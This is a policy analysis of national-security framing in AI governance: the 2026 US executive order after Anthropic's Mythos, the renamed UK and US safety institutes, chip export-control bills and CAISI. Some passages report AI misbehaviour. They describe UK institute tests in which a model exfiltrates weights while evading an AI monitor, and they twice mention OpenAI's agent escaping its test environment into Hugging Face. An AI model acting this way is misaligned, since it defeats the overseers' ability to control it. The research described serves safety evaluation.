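Framing AI risk as a national-security problem changes policy if somebody gains or loses a power, a duty, a budget or a subject of study. Otherwise, it changes only the words. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promoted the Chip Security Act by talking about Chinese missiles, but the bill stayed the same. If the fund had rewritten a bill on audits so that auditors looked only for Chinese spies, the framing would have changed the policy.

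People also use national security to argue both for and against government oversight of AI, and a hawk can sincerely believe both arguments. One is that a model could help an attacker black out a city, so officials should examine it before anyone else gets it. The other is that China is close behind in the AI race, so officials should leave American developers alone.

### The White House after Mythos

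At the start of spring 2026, the Trump administration opposed rules for frontier models and was at odds with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Around the start of March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to a limited set of partners.

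Officials reacted quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. By early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's models despite the blacklisting, and was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Officials also feared the political fallout if an AI-enabled cyberattack did serious damage, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI*, which cites the New York Times. Some wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block their release.

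The White House planned a signing ceremony for an AI executive order on 21 May but cancelled it at the last minute, after technology executives objected and the president and his advisers had doubts. On 2 June Trump signed a milder order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Developers can decline, and the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the order as a way to put off the decision about rules.

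In securitization theory's terms, Anthropic was a speaker and the White House was its audience, which accepted the threat but refused the exceptional measure. CSIS concludes that worry about Mythos barely changed the administration's overall approach, and notes that most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. That is a fair judgement of the order's legal force, but the politics had changed. An administration that had scrapped its predecessor's AI rules was now asking to inspect models before release, and one of its senior economists had compared them to drugs.

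It is harder to say how much of this was due to Mythos. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that, according to one person familiar with the plans who spoke to Axios, the testing framework was in the works before the model appeared, so Mythos may have sped up a plan officials already wanted. A Treasury secretary also didn't need special framing to see that a model able to break into bank software was a security matter. A lab would have found it much harder to make that case about a model that was good at deceiving its own developers.

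### What the frame alters

A national-security framing can change which congressional committee handles a bill, but only if it changes the bill's text, because bills are assigned according to the law they would change. A bill about consumer products normally goes to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, while export controls go to Foreign Affairs and the yearly defence bill goes to Armed Services. A testing requirement written as a duty of the Pentagon would therefore go to different members, and probably more hawks, than one written as a duty of companies towards their customers.

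The June order shows the same choice among agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA design the scheme for early access, and the NSA's director decides which models it covers. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is among those they consult. BGR notes that the May draft had not given the commerce secretary even a consulting role. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy* describes a general pattern in which the administration governs AI through cybersecurity, procurement and similar channels and avoids creating a regulator.

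Agencies look for the dangers they know. Under the order, officials decide whether a model is covered by measuring only its "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that misled its developers but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. This gap may be smaller than it seems, because the models that are best at hacking are often the most capable in general. A cyber threshold will therefore cover many of the systems that worry safety advocates, but officials will test those systems only for hacking.

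They will also do so in secret. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, and officials share results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". There is a good reason for this, since a detailed public test of whether a model can attack a power station would help somebody planning to attack one. But transparency fits this frame worst of the six families of measures, because outside researchers cannot judge whether a classified threshold is too high, and the public cannot learn that a developer released a model against advice.

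The national-security frame naturally directs suspicion at adversaries' models, though the June order deals mainly with American ones because Americans had built the hacking systems that alarmed officials. The frame also changes the developer's role. Under a product-safety law, a developer has to show that its product is acceptable, whereas the order treats developers as partners whose secrets the government promises to guard from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Officials can protect a company from spies and also check its work, but they may find it awkward to accuse a partner of carelessness.

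### Two renamed institutes

Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes within four months of each other, so the effects of the new language can be compared. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the old remit, and its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives the new one. The US Department of Commerce announced the American change on 3 June in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) gives the American institute's earlier remit, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) gives the later one.

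| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Remit before | Misuse, harm to society (including bias), weak safeguards, loss of control | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights |
| Remit after | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones; foreign influence through adversaries' AI |
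| Whose models | All, wherever they come from | American and foreign |
| Loss of control | Kept in the remit, with its own researchers | Absent from the named examples |

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. That was not quite true, because the 2023 plan had included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. The institute kept some of its old work on social harm, including research on whether AI can manipulate people.

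Loss of control also stayed on the AI Security Institute's agenda. Kyle warned in a statement to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from malicious users, and the institute has researched such risks. *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute's autonomous systems team, which built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one test, a model has to smuggle out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system detecting it. A separate alignment team works on systems that pursue harmful ends and "are not under human control". In May 2026 the institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

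The British renaming was mostly a change of wording for safety advocates, but it changed policy for people whose main concern was discrimination. That group, which belonged to neither the safety nor the security camp, was hurt most by the new frame. Technology experts complained in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government was moving from safety to national security.

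The American case is odder, because the old institute already worked on national security. Before the renaming, the US Department of Commerce had announced a taskforce to test models with experts from the Pentagon, the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of energy and homeland security. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as CIO Dive reported. He kept the security tests but dropped "safety" from the institute's name and added "innovation".

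Observers disagreed about what the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute meant. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, ARI welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission", though if ARI wanted the institute to survive, it had a reason to describe it as unchanged. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) interpreted the change as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competition.

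In 2025 an official could have used the word "demonstrable" to set loss of control aside, on the ground that no model had ever escaped. That argument became harder to make after July 2026, when OpenAI's agent broke out of its test environment. The phrase "such as" also leaves room for risks that Lutnick did not name, so CAISI could study loss of control without a new remit, but the wording does not require it to.

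The British and American governments listed nearly the same dangers but reached different outcomes. Both used security language, so it cannot explain the difference. They probably differed because the British minister wanted to keep the research on loss of control, and told Parliament so, while his American counterpart mainly wanted to free companies from standards.

### Safety co-opted, regulation defeated

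Two academic critiques hold that security framing does active harm. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Their argument has four steps:

1. A society should decide by democratic means how much risk it will accept from a technology. Their model is nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.
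2. Nobody has set such a limit for AI.
3. AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own judgements, which they justify by pointing to an arms race and to speculative existential risks. In doing so they have borrowed terms from engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and emptied them of their stricter meaning.
4. Armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure therefore adopt systems that traditional safety engineering would reject, and adversaries can exploit the flaws. A policy that its supporters defend as good for security makes the country less secure.

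The second step is the strongest. The British institute said in 2023 that it would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for any release. The June order sets a threshold for which models officials examine, but not for how much harm is tolerable. An intelligence official sets that threshold using classified tests, a process Starr would be unlikely to consider democratic deliberation.

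The third step is weaker because it treats companies and safety advocates as one party. Some companies want to sell models to the military quickly, but the advocates in this coalition have asked for outside audits and incident reports, and some of them want development to slow down, which is unlikely to speed up adoption. Some organizations also still use the older engineering methods. The AI Security Institute maps the ways a model could escape control using fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back through its possible causes, and other methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. These methods can show how an accident might happen, but somebody still has to decide what likelihood of an accident is acceptable.

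The fourth step, military use, applies to the coalition only if testing for security leads to deployment for security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) expressed this suspicion when the British institute announced a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. Kyle's letter described the partnership as assessing what advanced AI can do in dual-use science, which has both peaceful and military uses. The suspicion is reasonable because staff who know a model's abilities can advise on using them, but assessing a model does not mean adopting it.

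Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three assumptions.

The first assumption is that a lead will last. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A hawk can answer that test scores bunch together near full marks, so a narrow gap in scores can hide a wider gap in ability. And if the lead is short, the hawk will want to lengthen it with tighter chip controls before giving any of it up. Fast diffusion is also a problem for Abiri's argument, because if a dangerous ability reaches other countries within months, an American rule can only delay its arrival.

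Abiri also disputes the assumption that rules slow companies down. He argues that clear rules often help by reducing uncertainty, and he points to environmental standards, which he credits with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. Much of the research he relies on is about environmental regulation, and one review he cites found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. That is enough to rebut the claim that rules are ruinous, but it is less reassuring about a compulsory wait before release, which hurts a laboratory more the faster its rivals improve.

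The last assumption is that going faster makes a country safer overall. Abiri is most persuasive against this one, arguing that deregulation would soon bring more cyberattacks and disinformation, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. A hawk who takes any of these risks seriously has to subtract them from the value of the lead, but politicians usually leave them out when they make the race argument.

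But this is itself a national-security argument, and Abiri uses it to defend regulation, so his article shows that security language can serve either side. The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, his leading example of the race argument, failed in Congress. The June order contains both arguments. It opens by attributing American leadership to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", then sets up secret tests because the technology is dangerous.

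### Whether the frame wins support

No sound experiment has measured whether security or AI-race language raises or lowers support for AI rules, and the closest experiments measured something else. A proper test would show people the same rule with randomly assigned justifications and compare how many supported it.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from 2019, comes closest to testing the effect of framing AI as a race with China. The researchers randomly assigned Americans to read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, one of two messages about the danger of an arms race, or nothing. They then asked about military investment in AI and about cooperation with China, including on common safety standards. The nationalist message had little effect. A warning that quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war cut agreement with military investment by 27%, but one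 that quoted Stephen Hawking had no such effect, so the result may depend on the messenger or on chance. The researchers did not ask about rules for developers.

Legislators matter more than the public for this coalition, and one experiment did test them. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 state legislators about AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails told a story, for instance about competition with China or about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Stories raised engagement by 30% over an email that only described the organisation behind the message. Economic and geopolitical emails did no better than social and ethical ones with legislators of either party. The sample was large and the researchers registered their plan in advance, but they measured engagement by whether legislators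 clicked a link or signed up for a webinar, which doesn't show how they would vote on AI bills.

Ordinary polls give hints about how national-security framing affects support for AI testing. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, found 71% support for mandatory safety testing before release and 59% for federal national-security testing. The figures were 72% and 65% among Republicans, and 72% and 56% among Democrats. The difference in support, though larger among Democrats, cannot be attributed to the framing because the two questions described different policies, one of them explicitly mandatory.

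Voters also seem able to want both American leadership in AI and stricter rules. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans surveyed rated the importance of that leadership at six or more out of ten. Yet a majority in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries chose between regulatory schemes with varying features, and on average they also favoured safety over innovation, even for military AI.

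If most voters already favour safety rules when pollsters mention China, framing AI risk as a national-security problem would change few of their minds. Its value to safety advocates would depend on whether it persuades a few dozen members of Congress and their staff. A future experiment could test that by sending congressional offices the same audit bill with different covering letters.

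## Export controls on chips

Hawks in Congress already treated chip exports as a national-security issue, so safety advocates did not have to reframe the issue to win their support. Since 2025 the two groups have backed mostly the same bills. By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include three of them in the 2027 defence bill, though Congress had not yet passed it.

### How the controls loosened

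American companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design the chips that train and run most advanced AI models. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, using machines from American, Japanese and Dutch companies. Chinese companies cannot yet make comparable chips in the quantities they need, so the United States and its allies can withhold something China needs at each stage. The first Trump administration restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China, and the Biden administration extended the controls to the chips themselves.

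Trump changed course in his second term, as Khawam recounts in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). In April 2025 his administration banned sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall below the existing limits, but reversed the ban a few months later. In December 2025 it agreed to sales of the far more powerful H200 in return for a 25% tariff. In January 2026 a BIS rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The rule caps exports of each chip at half its American sales, but that would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice as many as Chinese factories were expected to produce that year.

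David Sacks, the White House AI czar, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Huawei and other Chinese chip makers to take over the market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of this, according to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The hawks disagreed, and FDD Action argued in its June letter that Washington should not sell China any high-end chip that Chinese companies cannot make for themselves.

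### What the bills would do

The GAIN AI Act's rule that American customers come first would be close to an export ban as long as American companies want more chips than Nvidia can supply. If supply caught up with demand, the rule would restrict very little.

The January 2026 text of the AI OVERWATCH Act, as Khawam describes it, sorts chips into two tiers. For chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing a sale to a country of concern, and Congress could use that time to pass a resolution blocking the sale. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would in practice need two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has reviewed major arms sales this way since 1976. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, and none has stopped a sale.

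The review's record is poor, but in Khawam's account the more important oversight of arms sales happens before the formal notice. The State Department shows planned sales to the committees in confidence, and if a chair or senior minority member objects, the department generally delays the notice until they have resolved the objection. Chip sales would get similar scrutiny only if the Commerce Department adopted the same practice.

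Under the January text, the department would have to refuse every sale of the best chips, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models, to a country of concern, and nobody could waive the ban. The ban also covered weaker chips that reached the lower tier's processing limits, if companies first marketed them after 1 January 2026, so that chip makers could not design new products just under the higher limit.

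The Chip Security Act would require location checks on chips and would require companies to report signs that somebody has diverted their chips. One proposed way to check a location is to time how long a chip takes to answer a server in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. China cannot buy the most advanced ones, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, but it still has older machines that use deep ultraviolet. In its letter, FDD Action blames loose allied controls for most of this gap, which lets Huawei design capable but less efficient chips. The act would press allies, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, to match American restrictions.

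The Remote Access Security Act would restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips through the cloud. According to FDD Action's summary, it would also require American cloud providers to check who their customers are.

### One defeat and a second attempt

The GAIN AI Act reached the third stage of the ladder, passage by one chamber, when the Senate passed it in 2025 as part of the defence bill for 2026. Negotiators dropped it from the final text after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the act, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

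Supporters turned to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present. The White House did not change its position. Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority.

A few days before the vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted strikingly similar attacks on the bill, two of them with the same typo. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee and introduced the bill, blamed Nvidia. Nobody has established who funded the campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it.

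The coalition made its joint request in FDD Action's letter of 17 June. The letter's five requests correspond to the OVERWATCH, Remote Access Security, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, and the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which deals with distillation. The GAIN AI Act was no longer on the list. Two of the signers led safety groups, but the letter does not mention accidents or loss of control.

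In July, senators moved to put three of the five bills, OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH, into their version of the defence bill. Beijing called the restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its own version that month without the three bills. The vote was 216 to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The three bills were then in the same position as the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, with backing in the Senate but no place in the House version.

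The narrow House vote may have helped the export controls. If a few Republicans rejected the final defence bill, its managers would need Democratic votes, and senior Democrats wanted tighter controls. On 23 September, while Trump was meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the Senate minority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a news conference with Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim to press Trump on chip exports (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD were meanwhile lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). Warren asked Trump to confirm that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would not take part in the negotiations.

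### The Nvidia scandal and the Commerce rule

Officials suspected a company called Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The scandal drew attention to a dispute inside the administration. Caputo and Curi, who spoke to six people with knowledge of the discussions, reported that Trump had approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, but that Lutnick's department had failed to act each time. At the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the secretaries of state and defence argued for controls, while Lutnick warned that they would start a trade war with China. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

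Within two weeks the Commerce Department had issued a rule on remote access. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal. BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely credit their rules to other departments, and BIS seems to have been distancing itself from this one.

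The rule, which took effect on 19 November, restricts cloud access by controlling chip exports. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H200 chips. That is enough for ordinary business but far too few to train a frontier model. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing work among them. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

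The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. It makes an exception for many buyers with American headquarters.

One part of the rule went against a safety interest by formally repealing most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exports of some models' weights. The repeal had little practical effect because the administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. But an export classification for weights would have given officials a ready-made legal tool for controlling models, and they had already tried to apply export law to a model in June 2026.

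The November rule reached the fourth stage of the ladder in days, while the bills took most of a year to get into the defence bill. Whether the rule goes further depends largely on BIS, whose leadership had resisted acting against Megaspeed.

### The December agreement

*The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accused Washington of "protecting loopholes for China to exploit", and many members of Congress evidently agreed. Two House committees interviewed Huang on 1 December. On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, House and Senate leaders had already agreed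 to include them in the defense bill and needed only his approval. Shortly afterwards Scott opened a televised hearing at which senators questioned Huang.

The negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December. The reported terms are weaker in places than what supporters had asked for.

| Subject | Earlier proposal | Terms reported in December |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | A ban without waivers | A ban for at least 18 months |
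| Other advanced chips | Congress gets 30 days to block a sale | The same |
| Tracking | Location checks on exported chips | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| Chipmaking machines | Allies match American controls; no servicing of restricted machines in China | Allies get 150 days; servicing needs American permission |
| Cloud access | A separate bill | Language inside the OVERWATCH Act |
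| Distillation | Sanctions | In none of the three bills |

The January text fixed its limits for at least two years after the administration gave Congress a strategy for keeping America's lead in AI, a period Khawam thought would cover most of Trump's term. The new ban's 18 months could end in June 2028, with about seven months left in his term, if they start when he signs the bill in late December.

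The servicing change also matters because chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. A ban on servicing would gradually disable some of the machines China already owns, while a licence requirement would do so only if BIS refused the licences.

Trump's position is unclear. He allowed the H200 sales and his AI czar opposed the OVERWATCH Act, but he also approved action against diversion three times. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected a deal in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. Marketplace published that estimate on the day of Scott's endorsement,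 so it may already have been too low.

On 7 December, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the bill. He called the hearing with Huang the most bipartisan he had taken part in, and said more than 60% of Americans opposed sending the best chips to China. The figure came from a Ronald Reagan Institute survey published on 3 December, though he slightly overstated the finding. In that survey, 64% said chip trade policy should prioritize stopping China from gaining a military advantage in AI, while 24% preferred to let American companies sell abroad. Asked directly about strict limits on selling the most advanced chips to China, 57% supported them and 36% did not.

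### Who gains and who loses

Chip makers have the most to lose. The OVERWATCH Act would bar new generations of chips from a market that Khawam values at tens of billions of dollars. By December, however, Nvidia had less reason to fight, because it had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors not to expect revenue from China, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter. Beijing was partly responsible, since it had repeatedly told Chinese companies to delay or avoid purchases. At the Senate hearing, Banks complained that Huang was now claiming to support a measure that Nvidia had lobbied to kill.

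The Dutch lithography machine maker ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China and would bear much of the cost of the MATCH Act. The company has no constituency in Congress, which may be one reason the act got this far, although someone persuaded the negotiators to relax the servicing rule.

Some American companies stand to gain from export controls, including AI developers, whose Chinese competitors want American chips. These companies are the closest equivalent here to Yandle's bootleggers, who support a regulation because they profit from it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared selling the chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He has warned about catastrophic risk for years and may well be sincere, but his company would also benefit from the controls.

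Large cloud companies could also benefit. The January text of the OVERWATCH Act would exempt qualifying American providers from some licensing requirements when they install chips in countries outside the restricted list, as long as they keep ownership and control. Khawam names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as likely examples. The November rule also has an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. A rule that exempts established firms deserves suspicion by Yandle's list of signs. But there is also a legitimate security reason for the exemption, because Washington can police an American company in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. No public record shows that the cloud companies wrote the exemption.

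Whoever wrote the exemptions, they have a drawback for safety advocates because they encourage American companies to add computing power abroad even as China gets less.

### Do chip controls make AI safer?

A hawk's argument is finished once China has fewer chips. A safety advocate's argument needs several more steps:

1. Nobody can build a frontier model without large numbers of advanced chips.
2. Export controls reduce the number of chips that Chinese developers can use.
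3. Chinese developers therefore fall further behind, which leaves fewer developers at the frontier and gives American ones a longer lead.
4. A longer lead makes a catastrophe less likely.
5. Separately, chips that governments can trace would let them check whether a country is keeping a promise to limit its AI development.

Chinese researchers themselves support the first premise. In January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the shortage of computing power. Alibaba wants to buy chips, so the scientist has some incentive to stress the shortage, but Chinese companies' attempts to order millions of chips also suggest that it is real. The premise weakens over time, however, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips. Export controls can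 delay a Chinese developer for a few years, but they cannot hold it at the same level forever.

The most familiar objection to the second premise is smuggling. Huang acknowledged at the Senate hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives a figure of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024. The January 2026 rule would have permitted legal sales of more than six times as many H200-equivalents, though the comparison is rough because the smuggled chips were a mixture of models. Still, it suggests that legal sales can matter more than smuggling. Legal sales also make diversion harder to control. Exporters have to certify that their Chinese customers keep the chips from the military, but Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security pointed out that chips can change hands once they are inside China.

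Sacks's stronger objection is that if Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, which can then spend the money on better chips. Huawei and the smaller Chinese chip maker Cambricon did gain market share under the controls. But Beijing creates much of the incentive to build alternatives, so selling to China does not remove it. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips again in 2025, Beijing told companies not to buy them. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said in January 2026 that the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better". China will evidently pursue its own chips under either policy, and American sales would give its AI developers more computing power in the meantime.

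The MATCH Act is meant to slow that substitution. It would probably push China to develop its own lithography machines too, but those are harder to build than chips are to design, so the delay could be long. The plan depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments, which would give up their own companies' sales to protect an American lead.

Even if the controls widen the lead, the third and fourth premises do not follow as easily as they seem to. Suppose that without controls, an American laboratory would build the first dangerously capable model in January 2028 and a Chinese laboratory would follow in October. A chip ban that delayed the Chinese model until April 2029 would extend the lead from nine months to 15, which looks like a clear gain for safety.

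Now suppose that American laboratories buy the chips that China would have bought, and finish the first dangerous model in November 2027, two months earlier. Their lead grows to 17 months, which hawks will like even more, but safety researchers have two months less to prepare. These dates are invented, but chips withheld from China can go to American laboratories, and the purpose of the GAIN AI Act was to make that happen. The longer lead helps safety only if American developers or their government use some of it to slow down, and the chip bills don't require them to.

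Controls might also speed up the race by convincing Beijing that it has to win, but the evidence for this is thin. Although Beijing denounced the July amendment, Trump and Xi still met in September while the amendment was pending, and China kept working to build its own chips whether Washington tightened or relaxed the controls. A more certain limitation is that export controls do not restrict American laboratories. No restriction on sales to China would have stopped OpenAI's agent from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026.

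The fifth premise is the most valuable to someone worried about loss of control in any country, because it does not depend on who is ahead. If two governments promised not to train models above a certain size, each would want to know where the other's large collections of chips were. Location checks would provide some of that information, but they would not reveal what a chip was computing. The Chip Security Act also covers only exported chips, and a Chinese government would surely want to know about chips inside the United States too. The checks would still be a first step that companies and officials could learn from.

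The negotiators loosened this part. As reported, the act tells the Commerce Department to require tracking or inventories and seems to leave the choice to the department. If so, Lutnick's officials would decide how traceable the chips become. A chip that can verify its location provides evidence that its owner cannot easily fake, but an inventory can be little more than the owner's word unless somebody visits and counts the chips. Nvidia may end up doing more than the law requires. On 30 November it announced that the specialist cloud companies that rent out its chips abroad would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

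## State capability: government power to test, use and secure AI

The chip bills would leave officials to decide which sales to license and how closely to track exported chips. Hawks and safety advocates say they want the government to be better at work like this, and to understand both AI models and the chips they run on. That takes staff, money, legal powers and tools, which together make up state capability. But the two camps often want the government to be capable of different things.

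### Overseeing, using and protecting AI

Overseeing AI means finding out what a model can do and whether its developer has it under control. That is different from using models in defence and intelligence, or protecting their weights from theft by spies. A budget line can fund one of these without contributing to the others.

CAISI's $10 million a year pays for oversight. Its staff can check whether a model would help an amateur make a chemical weapon, but their findings do not improve military analysts' tools or laboratories' security.

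Funding for the NSA to run Anthropic's Mythos supports government use of AI. According to New York Times reporting cited in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the agency has used the model to test the defences of American military networks and has examined how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This work is not meant to show whether the model would deceive its developer.

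A grant to design tamper-resistant hardware for storing model weights would make theft harder, but it would not help anyone learn what the model can do. Such hardware is among the priorities that Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list in *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. Their top priority is a national policy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. They also want public money for security measures that no single company can justify commercially. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells AI security services, and they disclose that it could profit from their advice. The case for public money is still sound, because a laboratory that loses its weights to a foreign government bears only part of the harm and so will tend to spend too little on preventing the theft.

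### CAISI's work and its troubles

CAISI has access to models because developers agree to provide it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit CAISI's new remit. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, when CAISI had already completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. In June the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models too, Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon*. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the government has not disclosed the terms of the agreements or what it would do about a worrying result.

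CAISI tests for the cyber, biological and chemical risks in its remit and searches Chinese models for security flaws and hidden backdoors. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. (The longer name dates from autumn 2026, after Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI".) Campaigning against other countries' rules puts CAISI in an awkward position to recommend new ones at home.

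In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where he used to work. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the newest testing agreements. In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who gave that instruction.

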